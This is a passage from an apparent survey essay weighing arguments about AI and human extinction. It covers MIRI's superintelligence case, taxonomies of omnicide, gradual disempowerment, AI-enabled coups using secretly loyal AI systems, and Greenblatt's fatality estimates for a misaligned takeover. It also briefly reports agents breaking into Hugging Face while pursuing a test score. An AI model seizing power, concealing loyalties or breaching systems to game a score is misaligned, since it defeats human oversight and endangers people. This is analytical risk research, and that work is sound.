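4. For almost any goal, people who might switch the system off or change its aims are obstacles, and power and resources are useful.
5. A superintelligence will therefore come into conflict with people over control and resources, and it will win.

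None of this requires an AI to have feelings. In a passage quoted in Lawfare's review of the book, Yudkowsky and Soares say they will describe the chess engine Stockfish as "wanting" to win when it lays traps, defends its pieces and wins. To explain how training could produce the wrong goals, MIRI compares it to natural selection, which favoured humans who passed on their genes but produced humans who crave junk food. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

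The list does not specify a weapon. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest several in the book but admit that the exact angle of attack is "a hard call". Quirk quotes this admission in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* and warns readers not to focus on how implausible one method seems when only one of many has to work. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) makes a similar argument about capabilities. It lists advantages that AI could have over people, such as speed and mathematical ability, and claims that many of them would each be enough for AI to quickly outperform humans in science and engineering.

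An older post, *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, suggests testing arguments of this kind by filling in the details and then shrinking the argument until it fits on a T-shirt again. If it still holds up, it probably doesn't need every detail to be true at once. Passing this test is a fair defence against a critic who rules out one weapon and considers the matter closed. It doesn't show that any of the methods would work, and people can make mistakes when they add up many routes to one outcome.

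The claim is also conditional. According to *Book Review*, a sympathetic discussion of the book, the claim is that everyone dies if someone builds a superintelligence under roughly present conditions and with roughly current techniques. The reviewer would add "probably" to the prediction that everyone dies.

The chess analogy supports less of the argument than it seems to. Stockfish's programmers gave it the goal of winning, but nobody knows what a superintelligence would be trying to do, so we can't infer what would happen to humans from a prediction that it will succeed. The case for extinction also needs the claims about unintended goals and obstacles, and even an AI that took control might leave some people alive.

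Stockfish also starts each game with as many pieces as its opponent. A strong human player would beat it if it began with only a king and pawns, and an AI that relies on people for electricity and chips might be in a similarly weak position at first. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* adds that battles and elections may be too complex for any intelligence to understand and control perfectly. But the AI that Yudkowsky and Soares describe would only have to do sufficiently better than the people opposing it, which doesn't require perfect control.

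Asterisk's *More Was Possible* criticizes the book for spending whole chapters on what future superintelligences would want and very little space on how they would come about, and for barely defending fast takeoff. Fast takeoff is the idea that AI will leap from below human ability to far above it on nearly every intellectual task. If progress is gradual instead, developers could study the failures of weaker systems and correct them before building stronger ones. MIRI answers that many of the worst problems appear only in systems strong enough to be dangerous, so developers would have to solve them on the first attempt.

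Evidence can help resolve part of that disagreement. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 pursued a test score with some of the persistence MIRI describes, while people could still stop them. The incident supports MIRI's claim about goals and counts somewhat against the claim that the warning signs will come too late. It provides little evidence about problems that might appear only in much more capable systems.

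Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, call the book the closest thing to a canonical case for AI doom, but object that its claims are unfalsifiable. A forecast that specifies the outcome but not the steps leading to it is certainly hard to test before it is too late. The objection is weaker against the separate claims in the list, because researchers can check whether systems become more persistent as they get better at long tasks, and whether training gives them the goals that developers intended. If the results contradicted MIRI's claims, its 90 per cent estimate should fall considerably.

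### Five routes to the same outcome

Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong about superintelligence, AI might kill everyone in some other way. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could lead to omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans, into five categories based on who, if anyone, intends to kill. The categories cover every case, and a scenario that fits more than one goes into the first that fits. The paper illustrates each category with a story.

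| Who intends to kill | What happens in the story |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots take over jobs and then politics. Solar panels replace farmland because they are more profitable, and most people starve. |
| States | Countries program drone fleets to retaliate whenever a rival crosses a red line. Each response triggers another, and the war becomes global. |
| Institutions | Robotics companies fight governments. One company releases pathogens and keeps the vaccine for its own staff. |
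| Individuals | Terrorists rehearse an attack in simulated worlds until they have removed its flaws, then carry it out. |
| AI systems | Two AI systems seize the internet and many robots. With human allies they win a war, keep the survivors content for a time, and finally harvest them for materials. |

The first story has no villain and closely resembles gradual disempowerment. The others have very different villains. In the last, humans survive a takeover and die only once the AI systems can run an economy without them. Someone concerned only with extinction could therefore spend a career on bioweapons, automated warfare or the political rights of robots.

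These routes also need different kinds of prevention, as Critch and Tsimerman note, though they don't propose any. A treaty on automated weapons might stop the drone war but do nothing about the terrorists. Halting work on superintelligence would remove the danger that most worries MIRI, but it might not stop the drone war, because drones can kill without being smarter than people.

Some measures could even make matters worse. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes a conflict between control and distribution, similar to the one Richards and colleagues saw in limits on open models. Restricting the most powerful models to trusted parties might stop terrorists, but it could also help a few people gain too much power. A community that studied only one route to extinction could easily recommend a policy that made another more likely.

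The taxonomy is a limited defence of the focus on extinction. Its stories show that various routes are conceivable but give no probabilities for them. It also leaves out extinction through falling birth rates, because Critch and Tsimerman concentrate on more abrupt events. Omnicide also includes the deaths of almost everyone, so some of the stories might leave survivors. In the robotics war, most people die, but the company's staff might well survive because of their vaccine. For Parfit, that would make an immense difference, because the staff could have descendants.

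### A message people can coordinate on

Preventing an AI catastrophe would probably require many governments and companies to act together. Critch and Tsimerman argue that such cooperation requires some common knowledge that omnicide is plausible, meaning that people know it and know that others know it. An official might find the danger credible but keep quiet for fear of seeming eccentric. Critch and Tsimerman published their stories partly to make the subject easier to raise. The Center for AI Safety's statement may have had a similar effect, since an official who mentions extinction can now point to hundreds of scientists and other public figures who have warned about it.

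The risk of extinction also gives rival countries a common interest in not building superintelligence. No country gains by building it first if it would kill everyone, whereas each has a reason to get there before the others if it would give its makers control of the world. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sums up the case against racing. But this argument will persuade only leaders who think extinction is likely. A leader who puts the chance at 5 per cent, and otherwise expects to dominate the world, may well keep racing.

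A more modest argument concerns recruitment. *Why say ‘longtermism’ and not just ‘extinction risk’?* recommends talking publicly about reducing extinction risk as a more pragmatic way to interest new people than promoting longtermism. People can want humanity to survive without having any opinion about the very distant future.

There is little evidence that the risk of extinction unites people. Hutchinson thinks preventing extreme concentration of power has wider appeal, because many people find it more plausible than extinction. More everyday messages also did better in tests by Trippenbach and colleagues. But a popular message can lead to the wrong policy. A campaign about jobs might attract more supporters and produce laws that do nothing to stop a superintelligence. The case for extinction as a message is therefore stronger when the aim is an agreement not to build superintelligence than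 when it is to get the public interested in AI safety.

### When it makes sense to concentrate

A good message needn't determine what people work on. To decide that, a community has to ask how much each extra bit of work would achieve. In an invented example, scenario A, perhaps extinction, has a probability of 10 per cent and would cause a loss of 1, so its expected loss is 0.10. Scenario B, perhaps a lasting dictatorship with survivors, has a probability of 5 per cent and would cause a loss of 0.5, so its expected loss is 0.025.

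Suppose each unit of effort cuts either probability by the same amount, say 0.01 percentage points, however much effort has already been made. A unit spent on A then lowers the expected loss by 0.0001, while a unit spent on B lowers it by half as much, 0.00005. In this case, all the effort should go to A, the worse danger, until its probability reaches zero.

Research rarely works like that. The first people to study a problem can pursue the most promising ideas, and later arrivals find less to do. Hutchinson gives this as one reason why additional work on alignment may be less useful than it was, now that more people do it. A common way to represent such diminishing returns is with logarithms. Let a and b be the units of effort that go to A and B, with a + b = 100, and let the total benefit be:

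0.10 ln(a) + 0.025 ln(b)

A little extra effort then yields benefit at a rate of 0.10/a in A and 0.025/b in B. These rates are equal at the best split, since otherwise the community could do better by moving effort from one scenario to the other. They are equal when a is four times b, so 80 units should go to A and 20 to B.

A community that puts 99% of its effort into A and 1% into B is putting far too much into A. A little extra effort would yield about 0.001 per unit in A and 0.025 in B, or about 25 times as much good in B. Its members can therefore agree that A is the greater danger and still have good reason to send the next recruit to B. At a 50 to 50 split, the community is putting too little into A, where extra effort would do four times as much good as in B.

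Even with diminishing returns, it can be best for the community to put everything into one scenario. Suppose governments and other outsiders already devote 50 units to each scenario. The community's 100 units bring the total to 200, and the best split is 160 for A and 40 for B. B already has more than 40, so the community should put everything into A. If outsiders instead devote 100 units to A and none to B, the community should put 60 into A and 40 into B. A critic who looked only at the community's own budget would misjudge both cases.

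The best split also depends on the probabilities. Someone who agrees with MIRI might put A at 90 per cent and leave B unchanged. Ignoring outsiders, the best split is then about 97 to 3, so it is reasonable for that person to focus almost entirely on extinction.

So far the example has treated the scenarios as separate, but some work helps with both. Hutchinson mentions pausing AI development, which would give the world time to prepare for many risks, and protecting whistleblowers at AI companies, who could expose those risks. Other work reduces one risk but raises the other, as Windows on Theory warns. If a restriction on access to AI lowered the probability of A by one percentage point and raised that of B by two, the gain of 0.01 would cancel the loss of 0.01 even for someone who thought A was twice as bad, so spending more on the restriction would be pointless.

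A single researcher has little reason to split the working week 80/20 between A and B. It takes years to become good at aligning AI or at designing institutions that resist a coup, and one career adds too little to the total work on either danger for diminishing returns to matter much. A community of 100 people can have 80 working full time on A and 20 on B. If all 100 asked only which danger is worst, they would all choose A, so a newcomer should ask where one more person would help most, given what everyone else is doing and what the newcomer is good at.

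## The view that other permanent catastrophes deserve equal weight

Some writers accept that AI threatens humanity's whole future but think that extinction by a misaligned AI has received too much of the attention. They also worry that civilisation might collapse and never recover, that people might lose control of their own institutions, or that a dictator might become impossible to remove. Unlike the critics in Noema, who wanted existential risk to take up less of the agenda, these writers want the agenda to include more kinds of existential risk.

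### Small disruptions that add up

Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is that AI could cause an existential catastrophe through a series of smaller disruptions, rather than through a sudden act by a superintelligence, as in the decisive hypothesis. The disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission does little harm but the total may do irreversible damage.

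She is referring to the disruptions that AI ethicists already study, such as disinformation and mass surveillance. If she is right, some present harms are early stages of an existential risk, so the quarrel between people who work on present harms and people who work on existential risk is partly a mistake.

She illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER", named after the risks it combines.

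| Risk | The world of 2040 |
|---|---|
| **M**anipulation | Fakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. |
| **I**nsecurity | Criminals link hacked household devices into networks that attack power grids. Private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. |
| **S**urveillance and erosion of **T**rust | Democracies as well as autocracies watch their citizens constantly. |
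| **E**conomic destabilisation | Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. The richest 0.1 per cent control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth, and rival American and Chinese blocs have split the world economy. |
| **R**ights infringement | AI systems single people out for unfair scrutiny, and people who know they are being watched keep their opinions to themselves. |

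None of this has ended civilisation when an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts stop essential services, and already unstable financial markets collapse. People riot, and years of disinformation have left them too divided to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks begin to fail under the strain. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

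The cyberattack does so much damage because of what came before it. In a country with steady markets and trusted news, engineers would probably restore the power and daily life would resume. The state of society matters much less in the decisive scenario, because a single superintelligence can reach every important system and nothing restrains it.

Kasirzadeh also recommends different precautions for the two hypotheses. She favors central control of advanced AI, along the lines of nuclear non-proliferation, to prevent a decisive catastrophe. For an accumulative one, she wants many separate bodies to monitor different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. She thinks safety researchers should give the two hypotheses equal attention.

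The weakest part of her case is the claim that the collapse would be permanent. She considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected. Her example is COVID-19, which quickly disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. But the pandemic shows only that a shock can spread around the world. Economies recovered from it, so it isn't evidence that a collapse would be permanent, as an existential catastrophe must be.

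She also gives no probabilities. She sees no inherent reason to consider the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one, but that doesn't show they are equally likely. She hopes computer simulations of how the risks interact will provide better evidence.

### How people could lose influence

In gradual disempowerment, society may never collapse. People influence the economy, culture and the state explicitly when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also have implicit influence because these systems need their work. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that this implicit influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because they have never had to live without it.

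Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century, so the economy consists mostly of people making things for other people. If AI makes better and faster decisions, a company that insists on human oversight will lose business to companies that don't. People who expect AI to take over an occupation will stop training for it, which speeds up the change. As wages shrink, people will have less say in what the economy produces.

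The paper distinguishes two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may live well on investments or state payments while most economic activity serves purposes unrelated to them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. The early stages could be pleasant. In a simple model in the paper, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so several years of rising wages would be poor evidence against the danger.

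The paper's argument about culture draws on evolutionary theory. Some ideas spread because they help the people who hold them, and others because they exploit human weaknesses. But an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them, which limited the harm it could do. That limit would no longer apply if AI systems could invent ideas and pass them on to each other. An early and mostly harmless example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts ended up in the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now make other companies' models behave like Sydney.

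Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lives on taxes from AI to governments that live on oil revenue, which can more easily ignore their citizens. States also need people as soldiers and police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated forces might not refuse, and AI surveillance could detect a protest movement before it became large enough to matter. If AI systems also wrote and interpreted the law, it might become too complicated for anyone to use without AI's help.

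One might hope that these systems would keep each other in check, as when a government regulates an industry. The paper gives three reasons to doubt it:

- Power in one system buys power in the others, whether or not people benefit. Tobacco companies used their money to influence both legislation and public attitudes.
- Using one system to repair another can weaken the first. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it protects people from poverty, but they now depend on a state that no longer depends on them.
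- The same incentives push companies, governments and individuals towards AI at the same time, so there may be no healthy system left to correct the others.

The second reason is the most troubling because it implies that the obvious remedy is part of the problem. But it relies heavily on the comparison with oil states, which has exceptions. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive the change if they are in place beforehand.

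Aligning each AI system with its developers' intentions would not be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment, because people could lose influence overall even if every system worked as intended. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP, taxing the revenue it generates and requiring human oversight of critical decisions. They expect most limits on AI to work only temporarily, because a country that gives up the economic benefits will fall behind its rivals. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

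People who care only about extinction also have reason to worry about this. The paper quotes Andrew Critch's 2024 estimate of an additional 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually cede control of the Earth to AI in a way that led to extinction.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both of these accounts show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, with feedback loops that only make matters worse. But people who thought AI was ruining their lives would organise against it. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI. The people AI displaces are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the Luddites were.

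He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost their jobs or autonomy to it. The outcome could differ from place to place. The European Union, with its tradition of protecting workers, might cope with job losses that would cause upheaval elsewhere. This possibility is a problem for Kulveit and colleagues, who expect disempowerment to be global as well as permanent.

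He uses the term "social singularity" for an upheaval that people's expectations of advanced AI cause before the technology arrives, and that is large enough to change how AI develops. He compares the effect of these expectations to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail. Predictions about AI could also defeat themselves by alarming people into preventing the predicted outcome.

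Jedlička is right that the gradual scenarios are under-specified, but he overstates how passive people are in them. Kasirzadeh's scenario includes riots and wars, although they only deepen the crisis. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance and expect companies to use their growing wealth to overcome it. Neither explains when resistance would succeed.

The history he cites doesn't settle that. He concedes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived, that crushing a revolt could strengthen the existing order, and that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out. A violent conflict over AI could itself be a catastrophe. His criticism is a good reason to be less confident that disempowerment would be smooth and worldwide, but a weaker reason to think that people would keep control.

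### When a few people seize power

Resistance would be much harder if the people in charge no longer needed anyone else's cooperation. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine this danger in *AI-enabled coups*, a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They consider AI systems that surpass the best human experts at skills such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

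A summary of *AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators need soldiers and civil servants to stay in power, and any of these people might refuse to take part. Advanced AI could remove this check in three ways. Leaders could replace these people with an AI workforce loyal only to them. Someone could give AI systems a secret loyalty that is hard to detect, so that they appeared to serve the public or the army until the coup. Or a few people could have exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities, leaving everyone else unable to match their plans or weapons.

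Davidson described three routes to power in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, an interview with Wiblin (2025). Plotters could turn an existing military against the government. A private group could build its own AI-controlled armed forces. Or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on their power, perhaps without violence.

None of these routes requires a misaligned AI. The head of a company could use a faithfully obedient system in a coup, so progress on alignment could make this danger worse unless it comes with limits on whom the system will obey. According to a comment on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups*, plotters would also have to trust AI to seize power for them and couldn't easily use people to supervise it, so a misaligned system could take the power for itself. Measures that stop small groups from gaining unsupervised control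 of powerful AI would reduce both risks.

The speed of progress matters too. Hutchinson reasons that if AI went from useless to superintelligent in a few days, nobody would have time to plan a coup with it, and if progress were very slow, governments would have time to adapt. She thinks progress has been continuous and moderately fast, which gives ambitious people time to make plans but may not give governments time to stop them.

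No one has yet staged an AI-enabled coup, so the case for worrying about one depends on extrapolation, as does the case for worrying about AI takeover. The case for worrying about a coup has better precedents, because people have overthrown governments many times and elected leaders have often dismantled democracies. The idea that the result could be permanent is newer and less certain.

### Vast suffering

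Effective altruists use the term "s-risks" for the risk of futures with suffering on an enormous scale. In a comment on Hutchinson's post, Matthew Rendall suggests that growing concern about s-risks might explain why longtermists focus less on extinction, since people who prioritize preventing suffering over promoting happiness will fear a dystopia more than extinction.

Hutchinson replies that longtermists were already discussing s-risks before 2015. She agrees that s-risks are a reason to care less about extinction, but thinks the strongest arguments for worrying about them involve misaligned AI rather than humans in power. If so, s-risks are no reason to shift attention from AI takeover to power concentration.

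### Who guides the future

In *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, says that people who want to improve the future usually try to avoid outcomes with roughly no value, such as extinction or a misaligned AI takeover. He suggests that making good futures better may matter as much as avoiding those outcomes.

MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, express the choice in a simple model. Let S, for Surviving, be the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. Let F, for Flourishing, be the expected value of the future if we do avoid it. Then:

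expected value of the future ≈ S × F

Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of survival (S) is 0.8 and the value of the future if we survive (F) is 0.1, where 1 is the best future we could achieve. The expected value is S × F, or 0.08. Eliminating every risk to survival would raise it to 0.10, while doubling F would raise it to 0.16. If F is instead 0.9, the expected value is 0.72. Eliminating the risks would then raise it to 0.90, while making the future perfect would raise it only to 0.80. In this model, flourishing deserves priority over survival only if the default future is far from the best one.

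Whether other permanent catastrophes deserve as much weight as extinction depends partly on ethics. In a comment on Hutchinson's post, Rafael Ruiz contrasts "easygoing" views, on which a world of great human lives has most of the value possible, with "fussy" views, on which we could easily survive and still miss nearly all of it. On a fussy view, a civilisation might go badly wrong by mistreating digital minds or dividing up the resources of space badly. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* gives an example of work on flourishing: helping future people reach correct moral views about digital beings.

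MacAskill claims only that work on flourishing is "in the same ballpark of priority" as work on survival. He thinks flourishing has more at stake and fewer people working on it, but that progress on it is probably harder. In *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, a reader finds the central argument surprisingly robust but the speculation about the future excessive. Speculation is hard to avoid because nobody can measure F.

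In his 2026 reply to Hutchinson, he went further, arguing that AI safety isn't about extinction in the sense that matters to longtermists. He thinks that in essentially every case where AI displaces humans, the AI would still spread into space. He also expects humans to survive in most of these cases (see the next section). Either way, there would be a long future, and AI safety affects "who we want to guide the future". He adds that even if a pandemic killed every human, another species capable of technology would probably evolve while the Earth was still habitable.

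He therefore thinks there is a less than 1 per cent chance that some event by 2100 will stop Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars, but a more than 50 per cent chance that some event by then will meaningfully affect the long-term value of Earth-originating civilisation.

This directly challenges Bostrom's argument from the number of future lives. If AI replaced us, the future might still contain an enormous number of minds, but its value would depend on what those minds were like. If the AI systems had no experiences, a galaxy full of them might be worth no more than an empty one. The 1 per cent figure covers whether anything from Earth reaches the stars, but not whether that would be good.

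The two figures are personal judgments. MacAskill gave them in a comment, with reasons but no calculation, and they couldn't be calculated from data. For example, we know of only one planet where a technological species has evolved, so nobody can count how often another would evolve if the first died out. One commenter asked whether he had allowed for mirror life (synthetic organisms built from mirror-image molecules, against which other living things might have no defence) or for technologies of the next 75 years that could make it much easier to destroy the world. MacAskill also says the second figure would be lower if we counted only events whose long-run effects we can predict, but he doesn't say how much lower.

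Comparing the two percentages is also misleading unless we know how much a "meaningful" event would change the future. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of losing the entire future and a 50 per cent chance of an event that makes it 1 per cent worse. The expected losses are 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent, so the first danger is greater. If the second event would make the future 10 per cent worse, its expected loss is 5 per cent and the second danger is greater. MacAskill presumably has large changes in mind, but the argument depends on their size as much as on their probability.

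The figures don't show that people should stop working on misaligned AI, either. The 2025 essay counts a misaligned takeover as a failure to survive, while the 2026 reply counts it among the events that could change the value of the future, so it contributes to the 50 per cent. The reply gives a reason to care less about whether a takeover kills everyone, but the takeover itself remains a leading concern. MacAskill's case for favouring work on power concentration also depends on his claim that it receives far less money and labour than misalignment does.

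### Whether better values would last

The main reply to MacAskill is Hutchinson's worry that the effects of our actions wash out, since later generations might abandon better values.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a campaign has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, that success would make the future a tenth better, and that the improvement has a 1 in 100 chance of lasting. The expected gain is one millionth of the future's value (0.001 × 0.1 × 0.01). Work on extinction that saved ten millionths of that value would do ten times as much good. But if advanced AI raised the improvement's chance of lasting to 1 in 2, the campaign would do five times as much good as the work on extinction. The two camps' priorities can therefore depend almost entirely on how long they expect values and institutions to last.

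Jordan Arel, another commenter, argues that AI will soon make them more durable. If AI systems and the people who control them come to decide what happens, everyone else may have little time left to influence the long-run future. Hutchinson herself thinks it is easy to round a small chance of locking in values down to zero, and to round a good chance that preventing extinction has lasting effects up to certainty.

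The wash-out objection is also much stronger against some of these concerns than against others. There may be nobody left to defend the results of a moral campaign a thousand years from now, but an immortal dictator or an AI system that had seized power could keep working to stay in power. Someone who doubts that better values would last can therefore still think it worthwhile to prevent a coup or an AI takeover.

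## Would an AI takeover kill everyone?

Yudkowsky and Soares write in their book that if anyone builds superintelligence, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in *IABIED Book Review*). Other researchers who worry about AI takeover think that many people, perhaps most, would survive one.

### Three causes of death

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by Redwood Research in 2025, Ryan Greenblatt estimates how many of the people now alive would die if misaligned AI systems seized effectively all power. He guesses about half on average, with a 25 per cent chance that everyone dies. He describes the post as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, but he finds it implausible that a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone.

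He considers three causes of death:

- **Industrial expansion.** AI systems build industry on such a scale that people can't survive it, perhaps boiling the oceans with waste heat or taking the Earth apart for materials. He puts the chance that this kills everyone at 15 per cent.
- **The takeover itself.** Killing people might make it easier to seize power or keep it, and failed attempts along the way could kill many more. If industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, he gives this a 5 per cent chance of doing so.
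- **An active wish to kill.** People feature heavily in AI training, so an AI might end up with preferences about them that it satisfies by killing them or changing them beyond recognition. He gives this a 4 per cent chance of causing extinction.

These add up to 24 per cent, which he rounds to 25. Adding them slightly overstates the total because the same takeover could involve more than one cause. If the causes are independent, the total is 1 − (0.85 × 0.95 × 0.96), or about 22 per cent, but the difference hardly matters when the inputs are guesses.

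In the 75 per cent of cases without extinction, he thinks about 35 per cent of people would die on average. Expected deaths are therefore:

(0.25 × 100%) + (0.75 × 35%) ≈ 51%

With 8 billion people alive, that is about 4 billion deaths. Roughly half of them come from takeovers that leave survivors.

Greenblatt's 15 per cent estimate for industrial expansion starts from his view that a powerful AI with no reason to keep people alive would kill them all as a by-product of its projects. He thinks there is an 85 per cent chance that the AI has at least a small motive to spare people, and a 20 per cent chance that a small motive would not be enough. That gives a roughly 70 per cent chance (0.85 × 0.8) of a sufficient motive. He improves the odds of survival slightly because the AI might care about people a lot, or might not want to expand quickly. This leaves a 25 per cent chance that industrial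 expansion kills a large share of humanity, including the 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

His definitions also affect the result. He counts it as extinction if every human dies within 300 years because of the takeover. Uploading someone, which means scanning their brain and running it on a computer, doesn't count as death if they consent or would be fine with it on reflection. Drastically rewiring someone's personality without their consent does count as death, even if their body is still alive.

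### What it would cost to spare people

Greenblatt thinks a small motive to keep people alive would usually be enough, because doing so would take so little of a superintelligence's resources. An AI that wanted the resources of distant galaxies would lose some of them by waiting, since the expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach, but this happens over billions of years. He thinks protecting people would probably delay the AI by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, and that it would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach.

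For example, the AI could expand at full speed until it could build shelters, pause to move people into them, and then resume. Leaving the Earth habitable would take more of the AI's resources, though still probably less than a billionth. Keeping people only as uploads might take a trillionth. An AI with only a very weak motive to keep people alive might choose an option that uses fewer resources, so survivors could end up living in shelters on a ruined planet.

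Greenblatt gives three conditions under which a small motive would fail:

- The AI is so impatient that a month's delay costs it far more than a millionth of what it wants. He notes that most kinds of impatience would also make a takeover less likely, since the AI would gain less from a distant future and have more reason to make a deal with people.
- Several AI systems are racing to expand and can't coordinate, so any that stops to protect people loses a substantial share of the resources.
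- The AI cares slightly but never gets round to acting on it, as people and organisations often neglect cheap things that matter very little to them.

A small motive to spare people would also do little to prevent deaths from the other two causes. If an AI had to kill people to take over, it would have to care about them a great deal to hold back.

Yudkowsky does a similar calculation in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) but draws the opposite conclusion. He imagines a superintelligence surrounding the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth would mean giving up about 0.45 billionths of its energy. Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods billionaire, would lose the same fraction of a $170 billion fortune by giving you $77, and he won't do that just because he can afford it.

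Yudkowsky also doesn't think people could support themselves by trading with an AI. According to the law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. But the law doesn't guarantee that people could produce anything worth more to an AI than the land and sunlight they use. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but that work was often worth less than the cost of their hay.

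Yudkowsky is answering people who think the solar system is so big that even an AI with no concern for us would leave us alone, and he is right to reject that argument. But he also says that the billionaire Bernard Arnault could easily spend $77 on something he wanted. Yudkowsky calculates that keeping all of humanity alive, at 100 watts each, would take 800 gigawatts, or about two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output. So he and Greenblatt agree that sparing people would take few resources, but disagree about whether an AI would want to.

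### Whether an AI would care even slightly

Greenblatt thinks an AI's motive to keep humans alive could come from its own preferences or from trade. It might expect to meet aliens who would trade for living humans. It might also take part in acausal trade, in which two parties who never communicate each do what the other wants because each predicts that the other will do the same.

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* argues that an AI that took over might spare humans in case it was in a simulation. If humanity ever builds an aligned superintelligence, humanity could use a small part of its resources to simulate societies that are about to build superintelligence. An AI that had just taken over couldn't rule out that it was in one of these simulations and that the people running the simulation would reward it for sparing the humans there.

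A commenter on the Redwood Research post finds all this reasonable but puts the chance that an AI would care even "a little bit" at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Most of that comes from possible trade with aliens, and only about 1 percentage point comes from preferences the AI picks up in training. The commenter argues that developers who could make an AI care about people for their own sake would probably have prevented the takeover too, and that if they half succeeded, the AI would be more likely to fill the world with crude simulated humans who constantly praise it.

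Nearly all of the disagreement is about one guess, which Greenblatt puts at 85 per cent. Changing it to 10 to 15 per cent, and keeping the rest of his reasoning, raises the chance of extinction from about 25 per cent to more than 80 per cent.

Greenblatt has since become less confident. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he put the chance that an AI would care enough without any trade at 35 per cent. He also raised the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity from 25 to 35 per cent, and put the chance that it causes something effectively like extinction at 25 per cent. If that 25 per cent replaces his original 15 per cent, and his estimates for the other two causes stay the same, the total chance of extinction is about a third.

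In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would acquire preferences from whatever concepts appear in its training data. Even if it did acquire a faint preference for "free people getting what they want", they argue, its other preferences would distort this one, just as people who want to preserve nature might still eliminate the parasites. The AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for the destruction of humanity. Or it might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, because they are the most numerous.

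Much of this concerns whether people would flourish, not whether they would survive. In another of their examples, the AI governs people by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, which might be awful but isn't extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares are also less absolute in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* than in the title of the book. They expect superintelligence "to just kill us — but only mostly". The AI might keep records of people and sell them to aliens, who might run digital copies in a zoo, and it would then be debatable whether everyone had really died.

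Another commenter on the LessWrong copy argues that caring slightly about something doesn't imply devoting a small share of resources to it. If you value peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents, you buy only peaches rather than spending 1 per cent of your fruit budget on apples. Likewise, an AI that mildly preferred a living Earth might still choose an extra galaxy over it every time, because even a billionth of the reachable universe is enormous.

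Greenblatt replies that he means a different kind of caring, where the AI would give up a small share of its resources however rich it became. He points out that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. His example shows that minds can work this way, but people got their scruples from evolution and upbringing, and nobody knows whether AI training produces anything similar.

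Comparisons with animals don't settle the question either. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares says there are still horses because some people enjoy having them around, and that nobody knows how to make an AI feel that way about people. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* is more hopeful, arguing that the species people endanger are those that take a lot of resources to preserve, and that farm animals suffer because they are useful. It argues that superintelligent AI would have no use for people and so no reason to treat them badly. But the AI might have no reason to protect people either. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AI systems don't care about us at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

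### Killing people to win

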